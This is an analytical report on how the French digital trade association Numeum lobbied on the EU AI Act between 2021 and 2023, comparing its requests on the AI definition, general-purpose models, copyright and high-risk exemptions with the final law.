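# Numeum's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

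## Who Numeum is and how it took part in the negotiations

Numeum is the main trade association of French digital companies. Between 2021 and 2023 it lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the EU institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. In its published papers, Numeum accepted that there should be an AI Act but wanted it to be narrower and cheaper to comply with. Its requests covered the definition of AI, the treatment of general-purpose models (AI that can serve many purposes and go into many products), the list of high-risk uses, the cost of compliance, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's guidance before full release.

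### The association and its members

Two associations, Syntec Numérique and TECH IN France, merged to form Numeum on 18 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Numeum (2021) announced that it would represent 2,300 companies, which accounted for 85% of the French digital sector's turnover and 530,000 jobs. Most of these companies seem to have come from Syntec Numérique, which represented more than 2,000 companies according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Benoît Darde* (2021), the record of a parliamentary hearing in February 2021.

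The founders divided Numeum into two colleges, one for IT services firms and technology consultancies, the other for software publishers and online platforms. They promised a stronger presence in Brussels. They wanted the industry to speak with one voice by the first half of 2022, when France would hold the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws.

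The membership figures are Numeum's own and are rough. In December 2022 Numeum (2022) absorbed an association of small digital firms, formerly Cinov Numérique, and put its membership at 2,500. Its stated share of turnover stayed at 85%, so either the new members added very little turnover or Numeum did not recalculate the figure. A press release from Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2024), the French public service for victims of cyberattacks, still gave both numbers in October 2024.

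In September 2021, Numeum (2021) described half of its members as start-ups and very small firms. In July 2022, its *Consultation de l'Arcom sur l'accès aux données des plateformes en ligne* (2022) described the same 50% as start-ups and SMEs, a much wider class that in EU law includes companies with up to 249 employees. The paper also puts the members' combined turnover at €46 billion, an average of €20 million for each of the 2,300 companies, which few start-ups reach. Numeum has many small members, but most of the turnover must come from large ones. This matters because Numeum often argued from the burden on the smallest firms.

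The Act assigns duties by role, and many of these companies would hold more than one. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer, which the 2021 proposal called a "user", uses the system professionally. The proposal was aimed mainly at providers and less at users, as the French senators Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues (2023) observed in *Rapport d'information relatif à la proposition de législation européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*. A publisher that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and it is also a deployer if it screens its own applicants with another company's tool.

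The line between provider and user is harder to draw for IT services firms, because much of their work is adapting other companies' software to clients' needs. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user that changed a system's intended purpose became its provider and took on a provider's duties. Numeum and its German counterpart, Bitkom, cited this rule in a joint letter, *Progress on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The two associations described their combined membership of more than 4,000 companies as both developers and users of AI. Numeum later asked the legislators to let companies divide responsibilities by contract, perhaps because an association that represents both groups gains little by shifting duties from one to the other.

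### The law and its passage

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, setting obligations according to how dangerous a use of AI is. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet strict requirements. A system is classed as high-risk by its purpose, either as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as certain medical devices, or for a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outside body. Chatbots, deepfake tools and some other systems must meet transparency requirements towards the people who encounter them. Other uses carry no new obligations.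 The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models; legislators added those during the negotiations.

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, adopted their joint opinion on it, *Avis conjoint 05/2021 de l'EDPB et du CEPD* (2021), on 18 June, the day Numeum was founded. The proposal then went to the Council and the European Parliament, each of which had to settle its own version.

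The Council worked on the act under the Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies and adopted a general approach, the governments' agreed negotiating position, on 6 December 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the governments narrowed the definition of AI, added a filter to the high-risk class and wrote the first provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It lengthened the lists of bans and high-risk uses and added duties for generative AI, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). The Council's text was on the whole the more favourable starting point for a lobby that wanted a narrower law.

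Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), a French government information page published by Vie publique, dates their agreement to 8 December 2023.

### From the White Paper to the French presidency

The first paper in the series predates Numeum. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document that suggested binding rules for high-risk AI, and invited comments. Syntec Numérique filled in the questionnaire and on 12 June 2020 added a six-page note, *Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020). A year later, once there was a bill, Numeum replied to the Commission's consultation. The file is dated 23 July 2021, two weeks before the 6 August deadline given in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page by the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

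In November 2021, Numeum published its priorities for the coming French presidency, with a link to the July reply (Numeum, 2021). One of the paper's eight sections covers AI, and the others cover topics such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and the environment. Numeum put the AI section in the part on speeding up the spread of technology, while the part on better regulation deals with other laws.

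The passage begins from the promise of AI for growth and for Europe's position in the world, and calls for an open European approach that encourages innovation while protecting fundamental rights. Numeum then set out what the AI Act should secure. AI solutions developed in Europe must respect fundamental rights, be robust and rest on high-quality databases. Providers should be open with consumers about their use of the technology. The smallest companies, Numeum added, would need advice, financial support and "simple, streamlined processes" in order to comply. Three recommendations follow:

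- create an "ecosystem of excellence" and provide training on a large scale;
- encourage trust in AI;
- promote innovation and "self-regulation approaches".

None of these items refers to a particular article of the bill, and only the last is perhaps controversial. Elsewhere in the paper, Numeum asked legislators to specify the scope of the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the revised cybersecurity directive. It made no such request there for the AI Act, although the Act's scope became one of its main complaints in 2023.

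The November paper does not define self-regulation, but the 2020 note helps show what Numeum meant by it. The two have recognisably the same outline: a part on excellence, with a long passage on training, then a part on trust, then a call for self-regulation and rules that favour innovation. In the note, Syntec Numérique gave codes of conduct and certification schemes as examples of self-regulation. It said certification can take so long that companies give up, and proposed encouraging self-certification, especially for small firms. It also wanted a representative panel of companies to take part before the criteria were fixed. Syntec Numérique accepted in 2020 that high-risk uses would need specific regulation, so the term need not mean a replacement for law.

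In September 2021 Numeum launched Ethical AI, a voluntary scheme with a manifesto, a practical guide and a community of signatories. The guide came out of six workshops in late 2020 with 360 participants, from developers to lawyers, and covers loyalty, respect, transparency, fairness, control and safety. Numeum named 27 first signatories, including Accenture, Orange Business Services and Sage. They undertook to apply the guide's recommendations where applicable, promote the ethical side of their products and help revise the guide. The launch announcement mentions no audit or penalty. That is the main difference from the Commission's bill, under which a provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it, and national authorities can act against the provider afterwards.

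### The joint statements and letters

From the end of 2022, Numeum mostly wrote jointly with others. It signed two statements on the Act from DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels federation of national digital trade associations. Both of Numeum's parent associations had already belonged to the federation, as Syntec Numérique, Tech in France and AFNUM's *L'industrie numérique mondiale appelle les dirigeants à aligner leurs politiques* (2019) shows.

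DIGITALEUROPE's *The AI Act* (2022) appeared on 5 December 2022, one day before the Council adopted its general approach. That was too late to change the governments' position, and the signatories knew it, since they asked the Council to consider their points in the coming trilogues. Numeum posted its own version, *AI Act* (2022), on 9 December, with the sentence on the general approach updated and the four recommendations substantially unchanged.

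The first letter with Bitkom, in March 2023, was better timed, because Parliament was still three months from its vote and the two associations could comment on ideas under discussion there. Numeum's *AI Act* (2023), the web page for the letter, is dated 3 March and presents it as a contribution to the trilogues. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report from the same day, identifies the recipients as members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and other people in the EU institutions. French senators were working on the bill in the same weeks, and not all of them shared Numeum's aims. Gattolin and colleagues, in the report they filed on 30 March, asked for firmer rules on large digital companies and more bans, but also for tighter wording in Annex III.

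The last three documents date from the trilogues. Bitkom and Numeum sent *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023) to the co-legislators in October. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), mainly on general-purpose models and overlaps with sectoral law, followed on 23 November. On 27 November, eleven days before the negotiators reached a deal, Numeum argued in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) that copyright had no place in the AI Act and called for a longer debate among experts.

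| Date | Document | Co-signatories | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2020 (forerunner) | Syntec Numérique's note on the White Paper | None | European Commission |
| 23 July 2021 | Numeum's reply to the consultation on the proposal | None named | European Commission |
| November 2021 | Numeum's priorities for the French presidency | None | French presidency of the Council |
| 5 December 2022 | Joint statement with DIGITALEUROPE | DIGITALEUROPE and 28 other national associations | Member states |
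| 3 March 2023 | First letter by Bitkom and Numeum | Bitkom | MEPs and others in the EU institutions |
| October 2023 | Second letter by Bitkom and Numeum | Bitkom | Co-legislators in the trilogues |
| 23 November 2023 | Joint statement with DIGITALEUROPE | DIGITALEUROPE and 31 other associations, including Bitkom | None named |
| 27 November 2023 | Numeum's declaration on copyright | None named | The cultural world, public authorities and AI companies |

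Some of these papers are better evidence of what Numeum wanted than others. A text signed by some thirty associations is a compromise, so Numeum's signature shows what it was willing to accept. The Bitkom letters needed the agreement of only two parties and are more specific. No public Numeum paper on the Act is known from between November 2021 and December 2022, when the governments worked out their position, with France in the chair for six months.

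### Meetings and registers

Numeum described how it lobbied in a press release, *AI France Summit 2023* (2023), issued on 5 July 2023, the day after its annual AI conference in Paris and three weeks after Parliament's vote. It listed work sessions with MEPs, notes and position papers with the sector's European organisations, and regular meetings with officials. Numeum said it aimed to limit the Act's risks for French companies and now had to correct the bill's weaknesses in the last stretch of the legislative process. The release gives no names or dates for these meetings, so nobody can match them to particular amendments.

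Numeum also worked with the French government as a partner. Its president, Véronique Torner, said in the same release that it worked alongside the state on the national AI strategy. Renaud Vedel, the official who coordinated that strategy in 2021, had backed the Ethical AI scheme. Such work gives an association regular access to officials, though it is not lobbying on a bill.

How much Numeum spent on lobbying over the AI Act is unknown. Organisations declare their own spending in two public registers, but as a yearly total for all their lobbying, usually within a band, so neither register would show the cost of a campaign on a single law. The *Répertoire des représentants d'intérêts* (2024), kept by the French transparency authority HATVP, describes its purpose as informing citizens about relations between lobbyists and public officials. It covers French decision-makers, so meetings with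 MEPs fall outside it. The other is the EU Transparency Register, which LobbyFacts, a website that republishes its data, describes as voluntary.

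## Which software the law should cover

A company must know whether the AI Act covers its software before it can estimate what compliance will cost. Numeum disputed the Act's scope on three points. It got some of what it wanted on the definition of AI, less on the inclusion of general-purpose models, and very little on copyright.

### The definition of AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by technique. Article 3(1), on which governments commented in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working document, described an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in Annex I. The software also had to be able to "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect its surroundings, in pursuit of objectives that people had set. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence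 Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as inference engines and expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from data, while an expert system reaches conclusions by chaining together rules written by specialists. The list's entry on statistics was the widest, since it could cover a shop's forecast of next month's sales. The Commission would also have had the power to update the list without a new law.

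In its 2020 note on the White Paper, written before the Act was proposed, Syntec Numérique asked for a definition that would not cover thousands of products and services, and argued that AI was not a sector that needed a cross-cutting law. Some governments had similar doubts. Ireland commented that the definition "could capture ordinary automated processes that do not actually involve AI", which would burden companies unnecessarily.

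By October 2023, Bitkom and Numeum were asking legislators to concentrate on the learning AI of recent years rather than rule-based AI, which they said was dominant from the 1950s to the early 2000s. Otherwise, they wrote, the Act might extend to "traditional software" that has none of "the real risks raised by modern AI".

There are good arguments for the request. A programmer can read a rule-based program line by line, and its behaviour stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Some of the Act's requirements, such as those on the quality of training data, make little sense for a tax calculator that has no training data. Data protection and discrimination law apply to such software whether or not the Act does.

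The argument about thousands of products is weaker, because the risk-based approach places no new duties on most software that meets the definition. A rule-based stock-control program, for example, could have counted as AI under the 2021 text without costing its maker anything. The definition mattered most for rule-based software put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

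Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to people who earn less than €15,000 a year. A programmer writes a simple rule that multiplies the applicant's income last month by twelve and refuses the claim if the result is above €15,000. A seasonal worker earns €2,000 a month from June to September and nothing the rest of the year, or €8,000 in total. If the worker applies in September, the program estimates a yearly income of €24,000 and refuses the claim. A clerk who earns €1,200 a month, or €14,400 a year, gets the support.

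This program uses no machine learning and works exactly as its author intended, yet it rejects the poorer applicant and will reject every other seasonal worker with the same earnings who applies in September. Rule-based systems therefore present at least one of the real risks, if wrongly losing a benefit counts as one. The example does support the narrower claim that the faults of rule-based systems are easier to find and fix. Anyone who reads the code can see the mistake, while a similar bias in a trained model may be spread over millions of parameters.

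However, the worker sees only the refusal, and someone in the office needs a reason to read the code. The Act's requirements on documentation, testing and human oversight would provide one. This is the main argument for a definition based on what software does. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, favoured a definition of this kind, broad enough to cover future technology and focused on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions.

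The governments had moved some way towards the industry position well before the October letter. Their general approach of December 2022, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It dropped Annex I, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of an EU law) listed logistic regression and other statistical techniques as examples of machine learning. Another recital excluded systems that only carry out rules written by people, though the text still covered expert systems.

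BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, commended the Council's work on the definition. Hub France IA, an association with more than 150 members and partners in French AI, was less positive. In its *Position paper sur l’orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023), it said that the new reference to a system's autonomy would narrow the law but was legally vague.

The Council's text already excluded the simplest rule-based software when Bitkom and Numeum wrote in October 2023. Their request would also have excluded expert systems, which are rule-based AI too, but the final Act did not adopt this broader exclusion. Article 3(1) follows the OECD's definition and names no techniques. It covers "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which may adapt after deployment and which "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate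 outputs". Recital 12 keeps the Council's exclusion for systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but it counts systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI.

The law professor Philipp Hacker criticised the OECD wording two days after the political agreement, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He pointed out that the sum function in a spreadsheet also has an objective, an input and an output, so only the word "infers" separates AI from other software. He wanted the recitals to require a significant capacity to learn or adapt, which would have come close to Numeum's position. The final text makes adaptation optional.

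The Commission then had to explain what "infers" means. It consulted the public first, and the think tank CEPS analysed the answers for it. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports that many respondents wanted rule-based systems such as tax software left out, and that several feared developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape the law. Industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens less than 6%, so the number of calls for a narrow reading is not a good measure of public opinion.

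The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and other programs with fixed human-written rules, but include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. On this reading, the housing-support rule is not AI, even though it decides on a benefit. If the office replaced it with an expert system that reasoned from several hundred rules of benefits law, the new system would be AI and probably high-risk, although the seasonal worker could lose the same money under either system.

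The guidelines also exclude some software that learns from data, which Numeum had not asked for. They mention linear and logistic regression as established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a borrower's default, and lenders have long used it to score credit. The passage is about optimisation and is hard to follow, so a lender would be unwise to rely on it. The guidelines further exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a comment by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objected to this use of performance as a test and concluded that the guidelines "add to the confusion". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

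| Text | Fixed hand-written rule | Expert system | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Arguable | AI | AI |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Not AI | AI | AI |
| Bitkom and Numeum's request, October 2023 | Not AI | Not AI | Probably AI, since it learns from data |
| Final Act, 2024 | Not AI | AI | Not named |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Not AI | AI | Apparently not AI |

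### General-purpose AI

General-purpose models are hard to classify under a law that sorts software by use. Companies can build a translation tool, a customer-service chatbot and a program for ranking job applicants on the same language model, but only the ranking program is a high-risk use. The 2021 proposal did not address this problem. In 2022, the French presidency of the Council drafted requirements for general-purpose systems, with a definition that covered open-source software and tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

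In the general approach that December, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would adapt those requirements later, after consulting and assessing the impact, in an implementing act, a secondary law in which member states have a say.

In March 2023, Bitkom and Numeum wrote that they "object to the inclusion of GPAI into the scope" of the law, on the ground that a risk arises only in a specific use and not from a system's general functions. They also opposed an idea under discussion in Parliament to add generative AI to Annex III. Developers of generative AI would then have had to meet all the high-risk requirements whatever their customers did with it, which the two associations called "hardly feasible".

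The argument is serious because a provider of a high-risk system has to identify what could go wrong in the system's intended use. The developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to sort asylum applications, and cannot test it for every possible use. Hub France IA raised the same problem and added that several parties often build a pre-trained model together, especially in open-source projects. But it asked for duties that varied with the provider's situation, while Numeum and Bitkom asked for the law not to cover general-purpose AI.

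The two associations' position softened during 2023, although they had already accepted in March that developers of general-purpose systems should give customers the information they need to comply. In October they presented this as a fallback, saying that if legislators wanted to regulate such systems, they should concentrate on the exchange of information between companies. By then Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models, the large models that others build on, and a complete exclusion was probably no longer realistic. On 23 November Numeum signed the joint statement in which DIGITALEUROPE backed member states that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency.

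The October letter is slightly inconsistent. Its first point supports having "only higher-risk models in scope", which suggests that some models are risky enough to regulate. Two sentences later, Bitkom and Numeum reject any requirements that apply to foundation models as such. They may have meant models used in high-risk applications, since they recommended elsewhere in the letter that the Act regulate general-purpose AI only in such applications. If they meant a class of especially powerful models, they had changed their minds by 23 November, when both signed a statement that "high-impact" models could not be measured.

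These member states were mainly France, Germany and Italy, although DIGITALEUROPE did not name them. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments did not support the approach of the Spanish presidency, which was negotiating for the Council, at the end of November. In eighteen months, France had gone from drafting the first rules on general-purpose AI to resisting stricter ones.

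Fourteen AI specialists criticised the three governments' stance in *Le Monde* on 27 November. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) said that the talks were heading towards a voluntary code of conduct instead of binding rules. It described foundation models as unreliable and poorly understood even by their designers. It argued that if the law put nearly all the duties on the companies that build products with these models, those companies would answer for faults they had not caused. The signatories preferred Parliament's version, which required risk management, full documentation and tests by independent experts.

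A software publisher's recruitment tool might run on another company's model that gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign names. The publisher can test for the bias, filter the results, fine-tune the model or change supplier. It usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model from scratch, and every other customer has to deal with the same fault separately. Hacker made the economic argument that the model's developer should bear the duty because it can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker also cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which expected compliance to cost about 1% of development costs for models somewhat less advanced than the leading ones of the time. That figure is a forecast, but it suggests that developers of large models could afford to comply.

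Numeum was right that many risks depend on how a model is used, and no developer can foresee them all. The recruitment example shows that other risks are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. Exchanging information is not enough to deal with these, because the publisher learns about the fault but nobody is obliged to repair it. Many of Numeum's members are in the publisher's position and stand to gain from duties on the developers who supply their models.

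The final Act regulates models themselves and sets two levels of duties. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models and meet two copyright duties. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale effects on society. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

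*Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) explains that the law presumes a model belongs to the upper level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models itself.

For most models, the result is close to the transparency rules that Numeum supported in November 2023. But the legislators rejected Numeum's principle that duties should apply only to uses, and they created a class of high-impact models with stricter duties. Hacker called the minimum standards for other models "toothless" and wanted the stricter duties to start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the adopted threshold. Training compute is a crude measure of impact, and newer models may need less of it for the same abilities, so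 DIGITALEUROPE's doubts about measurement had some basis.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Copyright

Developers train generative models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive already covered this by allowing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. In the trilogues, negotiators debated whether the AI Act should add duties of its own.

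In October 2023, Bitkom and Numeum had objected that copyright, the rule of law and environmental protection did not belong in a product safety law. On 27 November, with the last round of negotiations planned for 6 December, Numeum devoted a declaration to copyright. It said the Act was the wrong place to deal with the subject and warned of an "AI Copyright Act" put together at the last minute. It wanted an impact study first, and a debate including rights holders, researchers, AI companies and citizens. It argued that hasty rules would hurt small AI companies and start-ups most. Numeum said it was not opposed in principle and invited the cultural world to work with it on a common French position.

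Numeum had a point about the procedure. The Commission had not proposed copyright rules in 2021, and a few days at the end of a negotiation are not much time for a difficult subject. Its evidence that the existing law worked is less convincing. Numeum took rights holders' widespread recent use of their opt-out as proof that the framework was effective, but this shows only that they wanted the opt-out, not that developers respected it. A novelist who has opted out cannot inspect a company's training data to check. For rights holders, this is the strongest reason to put a disclosure duty on developers, and the AI Act was the law about to regulate them.

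Ho-Dac notes that the Act goes beyond ordinary product safety rules by covering risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Bitkom and Numeum had themselves praised its safeguards for fundamental rights in the October letter.

The legislators applied the copyright duties to every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not. Each provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Hacker found both duties reasonable and thought that only a company that systematically violated copyright would do without such a policy. But Hacker also warned that an account of every item in the training data would be far too expensive. The summary doesn't have to be that detailed, so a novelist may learn which large collections a developer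 used but not whether they included a particular book. The Act leaves the underlying copyright rules unchanged, including the 2019 opt-out that Numeum had defended.

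## Which uses should count as high-risk

Providers of software that meets the Act's definition of AI have few obligations unless the Act also classes the software as high-risk. Numeum accepted that the law should sort systems by use and that some uses needed strict rules. It objected that the 2021 proposal made every system on the Commission's list high-risk, even if the system played only a small part in a decision. The final Act includes an exemption like the one Numeum wanted, but with tighter conditions. It also includes a reduced version of an impact assessment that Numeum opposed.

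### The list and the request for an exemption

Article 6 of the proposal set out two ways an AI system could count as high-risk. The first covered AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, whether the system was a safety component or the whole product.

The second route was Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the particular uses listed within each area count. The list covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not software that assesses only companies, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. Under the proposal, a listed system was automatically high-risk, and its provider could not avoid this by arguing that the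 particular product was harmless.

Bitkom and Numeum objected to this automatic effect in the first point of their March 2023 letter. They called classification by use "the right approach" but thought it did not fully reflect the different roles a system can play. They therefore asked for "an additional layer", a check on whether a listed system really posed a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that did not would be exempt. The two associations did not say who should decide, but they asked for a procedure that "avoids delayed market access", which would be hard to combine with prior approval by an authority.

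Syntec Numérique had made the case in more detail in 2020, arguing that the same application, used for the same purpose, can carry different risks in different businesses, depending on how each one integrates it. It wanted case-by-case assessments that considered both the likelihood and the severity of harm. It also wanted them to include the benefits of AI and the downsides of not using it. For instance, a hospital that rejects an imperfect diagnostic tool may go on missing tumours that the tool would have found. This last request is the hardest to put into law, because a provider has a strong incentive to estimate the benefits of its own product generously, and the people who benefit are often not the ones who are harmed.

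A hiring example shows what the associations had in mind. Suppose a software publisher sells two tools to employers. The first copies each CV's details into a standard form so that recruiters can search them. The second reads 400 CVs and lists the ten best candidates for the recruiter. Annex III covered AI for recruitment, so under the 2021 proposal both tools were probably high-risk. The publisher would have needed risk management, technical documentation and human oversight even for the first tool, which does roughly the work of a typist. The second tool has far more influence, because the recruiter can open the other 390 CVs but may never do so.

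The first tool can still do some harm. If it doesn't recognise a foreign engineering degree and leaves the field blank, a search for engineers will miss that applicant. But the publisher can test for this by comparing the forms with the original CVs, whereas nobody has a correct ranking to compare the second tool's list with. Numeum was right that the two tools should not have the same obligations.

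### The objection that companies would exempt themselves

Opponents of an exemption mainly argued that the companies with most to gain from it would apply it themselves. In July 2023, as the trilogues began, 150 organisations asked the negotiators to remove any "additional layer" and return to the Commission's automatic rule. Their statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations*, warned that a discretionary test would encourage larger companies in particular to under-classify their systems.

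A second statement, BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), followed on 7 September with 118 signatories, including consumer and digital rights groups. Access Now, one of the signatories, set out the problems they expected. Companies would no longer know for certain which systems were high-risk, and member states would interpret the term differently. National authorities would lack the staff to check providers' self-assessments. Unscrupulous developers could avoid the rules and undercut responsible ones. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators to ensure the AI Act upholds the rule of law*, a letter from the same month, added that public authorities could exempt their own systems too.

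The signatories described this as a unilateral decision by the developer, which was accurate for the Council's version but less so for Parliament's. The Council's general approach of December 2022 exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision being made. A publisher might have claimed this exemption for the ranking tool, since a human recruiter makes the final choice. Parliament's version exempted systems that posed no significant risk, but the provider had to notify a national authority, which then had three months to respond. Access Now mentioned this procedure only in a footnote.

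Providers already judge much of their own compliance, because most systems on the high-risk list need no outside check before sale. But they must still meet the requirements for those systems and can be held to them later. A provider that exempts its system does not have to meet those requirements, so a wrong exemption does more damage than a lenient self-assessment.

The French Senate's European affairs committee had suggested another way to narrow the class. *Proposition de résolution européenne*, by Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues (2023), recommended describing the uses in Annex III more precisely, so that companies would not have to comply with rules never meant for them. The committee unanimously adopted the same points as a political opinion on 30 March 2023, and its chair sent them to the president of the European Parliament (Sénat, 2023). The senators' concern was close to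 Numeum's, but they did not propose that providers should judge individual products.

The senators also wanted to add to the list systems that set insurance premiums, prioritise police call-outs or could harm the rights of vulnerable people, especially children. They wanted to include social media algorithms that promote disinformation and divisive content to keep users online. Scientists and practitioners would review changes to the list beforehand, using documented evidence.

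If the entry on recruitment had covered only systems that rank, score or filter applicants, the CV formatter would have been outside it, and its provider would not have needed an exemption. But to write categories this sharp, legislators would have to foresee such distinctions for every use on the list, and amend the list whenever they missed one. The final Annex III includes life and health insurance pricing and the dispatch of police, but not social media recommendations. The senators deserve little credit for the insurance entry, because the governments had already added it in December 2022.

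### The exemption in the final Act

The negotiators kept an exemption but replaced the general tests with a list of tasks. In the final text, given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, paragraph 3 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and says that this is so if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Act's recitals and the Commission's draft guidelines:

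- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

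A system that profiles people is not exempt even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or financial situation. In its *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (October 2023), DOT Europe objected to this exception on behalf of large internet companies and wanted profiling to count as high-risk only if it had significant legal effects on the individual. The negotiators kept the broader rule, so most tools that evaluate people do not qualify for the exemption.

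The rule can also apply to tools that do not judge applicants. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such software could qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

For the two hiring tools, the draft guidelines give the result Numeum would have wanted. A system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt. One that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, and adding a requirement for human review does not change this. The Commission also considers software high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and it produces a shortlist of matching profiles. The publisher of the CV formatter could therefore lose its exemption if it improved its search function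 in this way.

The exemption is narrower than the case-by-case judgment the associations had asked for. According to the Commission, providers must interpret the four conditions narrowly and cannot rely on a separate assessment of risk. Even a publisher with excellent evidence that its ranking tool treats applicants fairly cannot exempt it.

Syntec Numérique's two criteria appear elsewhere in the law. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 7 of the Act's French text, the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the Commission to consider the likely benefits of a use before adding it to Annex III. Both criteria therefore affect what goes on the list, but a provider can't use them to take its own product off it.

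Numeum did better on speed, because Article 6(4) lets a provider decide for itself whether its system is high-risk, without waiting for an authority's answer. The provider must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the documentation at any time, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This meets part of the civil-society objection, since there is a public record of exempted systems. The authorities still need enough staff to find the doubtful cases among the entries.

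| Version | When a listed system is exempt | Who decides | Wait for an authority's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Never | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Its output is purely accessory to the decision | Provider | None |
| Bitkom and Numeum's request, March 2023 | It poses no high risk | Not specified | None that delays sale |
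| Parliament's position, June 2023 | It poses no significant risk | Provider, after notifying an authority | Up to three months |
| Final Act, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does no profiling | Provider, with documentation and registration | None |

The Commission later proposed abolishing the registration of exempted systems, which would have made it difficult for authorities to find out which systems providers had exempted. Parliament and the Council restored registration in the 2026 amendments to the Act, although providers now have to enter less information, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also clarify the first route into the high-risk class by specifying that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

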